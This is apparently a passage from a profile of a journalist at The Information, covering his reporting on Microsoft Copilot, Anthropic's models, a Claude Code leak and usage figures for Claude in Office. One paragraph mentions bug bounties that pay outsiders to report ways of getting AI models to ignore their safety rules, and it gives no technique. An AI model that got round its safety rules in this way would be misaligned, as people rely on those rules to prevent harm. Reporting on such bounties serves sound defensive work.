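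Holmes's security reporting also increasingly covered AI companies. In spring 2026, he wrote a brief about the leak of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Source code can reveal features a company hasn't announced, and Holmes, Rocket Drew and Palazzolo followed up with a column in The Information about one of them, an always-on agent called Kairos. Anthropic said the leak was "caused by human error, not a security breach" and had exposed no sensitive customer data. Facebook made a similar distinction in 2021, when it insisted that nobody had hacked its systems, but the distinction is fairer in Anthropic's case because the leak mainly harmed Anthropic itself.

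He also wrote "Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models", an article about payments for finding flaws in AI models, for a special report in 2025. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws privately, so that the companies can fix them before criminals find them. In AI models, the flaws can include ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. These are harder to fix than ordinary bugs because there may be no single faulty line of code.

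### Columns and broadcasts

Holmes is most likely to give his own opinions in his columns, but they contain few. Most of the columns appear in Applied AI, a newsletter at The Information about how businesses use AI. Two columns include judgments about products and revenue. One, in The Information, is headlined "A Reality Check on Agents", which implies some skepticism about the sales talk. In the other, *How Microsoft Escaped the AI Margin Squeeze; An FDE Boom*, Holmes and McLaughlin begin by saying that Microsoft had both good and bad news: more customers were using its copilots, but many weren't paying.

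He also discusses his stories on TITV, The Information's weekday streaming show. In December 2025 he discussed the sales targets, and later Nadella's work on Copilot. In April 2026 he discussed Microsoft's plan for autonomous agents modelled on OpenClaw, an always-on agent, according to the description of The Information's *Microsoft's OpenClaw-inspired Copilot Features & Slowed AI Spending* (2026). The descriptions list his topics but don't quote him.

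Holmes is not known to have commented publicly on the risks of advanced AI. His reporting on leaks and flaws doesn't show what he thinks about them, because a reporter can cover a security problem without holding any view about how dangerous AI will become.

### Lamanna's account of Copilot

Holmes's October 2026 article *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* profiled Charles Lamanna, who had just taken charge of Office. Lamanna spoke on the record for its inside account of Microsoft's turn to Anthropic. In summer 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna asked Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models, a request he told Holmes was "heresy" at the time.

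According to Parekh's account of the profile, Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, resisted paying Anthropic's price because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at the math in Excel and made better-looking slides. Lamanna also argued that it would be "dangerous" to build Copilot around a single company's models for too long, referring to commercial and technical dependence.

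By October, Copilot had more than 30 million corporate users, over twice as many as at the start of the year. This fits the 15 million paid seats that Microsoft had earlier reported to TechFinitive (*Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*) while disputing a Wall Street Journal report that growth was stagnating. Paid seats don't show how much people use the product, and a column in The Information reported that Microsoft was offering some large customers money for staff training if they bought many seats. The growth is good evidence that Lamanna could sell Copilot, but weaker evidence for the headline's claim that he had "fixed" it.

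Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, or very roughly $67 per user. To limit the bill, Lamanna's teams built a router, a program that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it well. As OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot use them more for longer tasks, because they cost Microsoft nothing extra. This partly reversed the effort to depend less on OpenAI, although Microsoft could now choose between the two suppliers.

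Copilot's pricing was changing for a similar reason. Lamanna told GeekWire that agents would bring "a massive surge of demand" because they run nonstop. A monthly fee per employee works badly when some employees' agents run all night and others hardly run, and Microsoft has been moving towards charging by use. The new Copilot app also included Autopilot, an always-on agent inspired by OpenClaw, about six months after The Information reported that Microsoft was planning such features.

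### Claude inside Office

Holmes was still covering Microsoft for The Information in mid-November 2026. He reported in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* on internal Microsoft figures about people who use Claude inside Office programs, for example to sort email. Anthropic's latest move into business software had unsettled Microsoft's investors the week before, but the internal figures looked less threatening, "at least so far". Seyfferth (2026) summarised the finding for German readers in *Microsoft-Daten*, writing that Claude was failing to match Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook.

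Microsoft runs these programs, so it can presumably count how often people open Claude in them, but it can see much less of what they do elsewhere. Claude can also create spreadsheets and slides in its own app, and employees who work there may never open Claude in Excel. If Anthropic were drawing people away from Office altogether, Claude's use inside Office could stay flat while the threat to Microsoft grew.

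Copilot also has an advantage in Office. Microsoft builds it into the software and sells it to employers who already have a contract, while Claude has to attract users inside a competitor's product. That advantage could explain a gap in usage even if people who had tried both preferred Claude.

The comparison is also between two products, not their underlying models. Some of Copilot's work runs on Anthropic's models, so a person who chooses Copilot over Claude in Excel may still be using Claude. Anthropic still gets paid in that case, though it would probably rather have the customer directly.

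The figures also suited Microsoft in a week when its investors were worried. They could still be right, and companies are often more candid in their internal numbers than in their public ones. But Anthropic's own usage data, covering Claude both inside and outside Office, would be a much better test of whether it was stalling.
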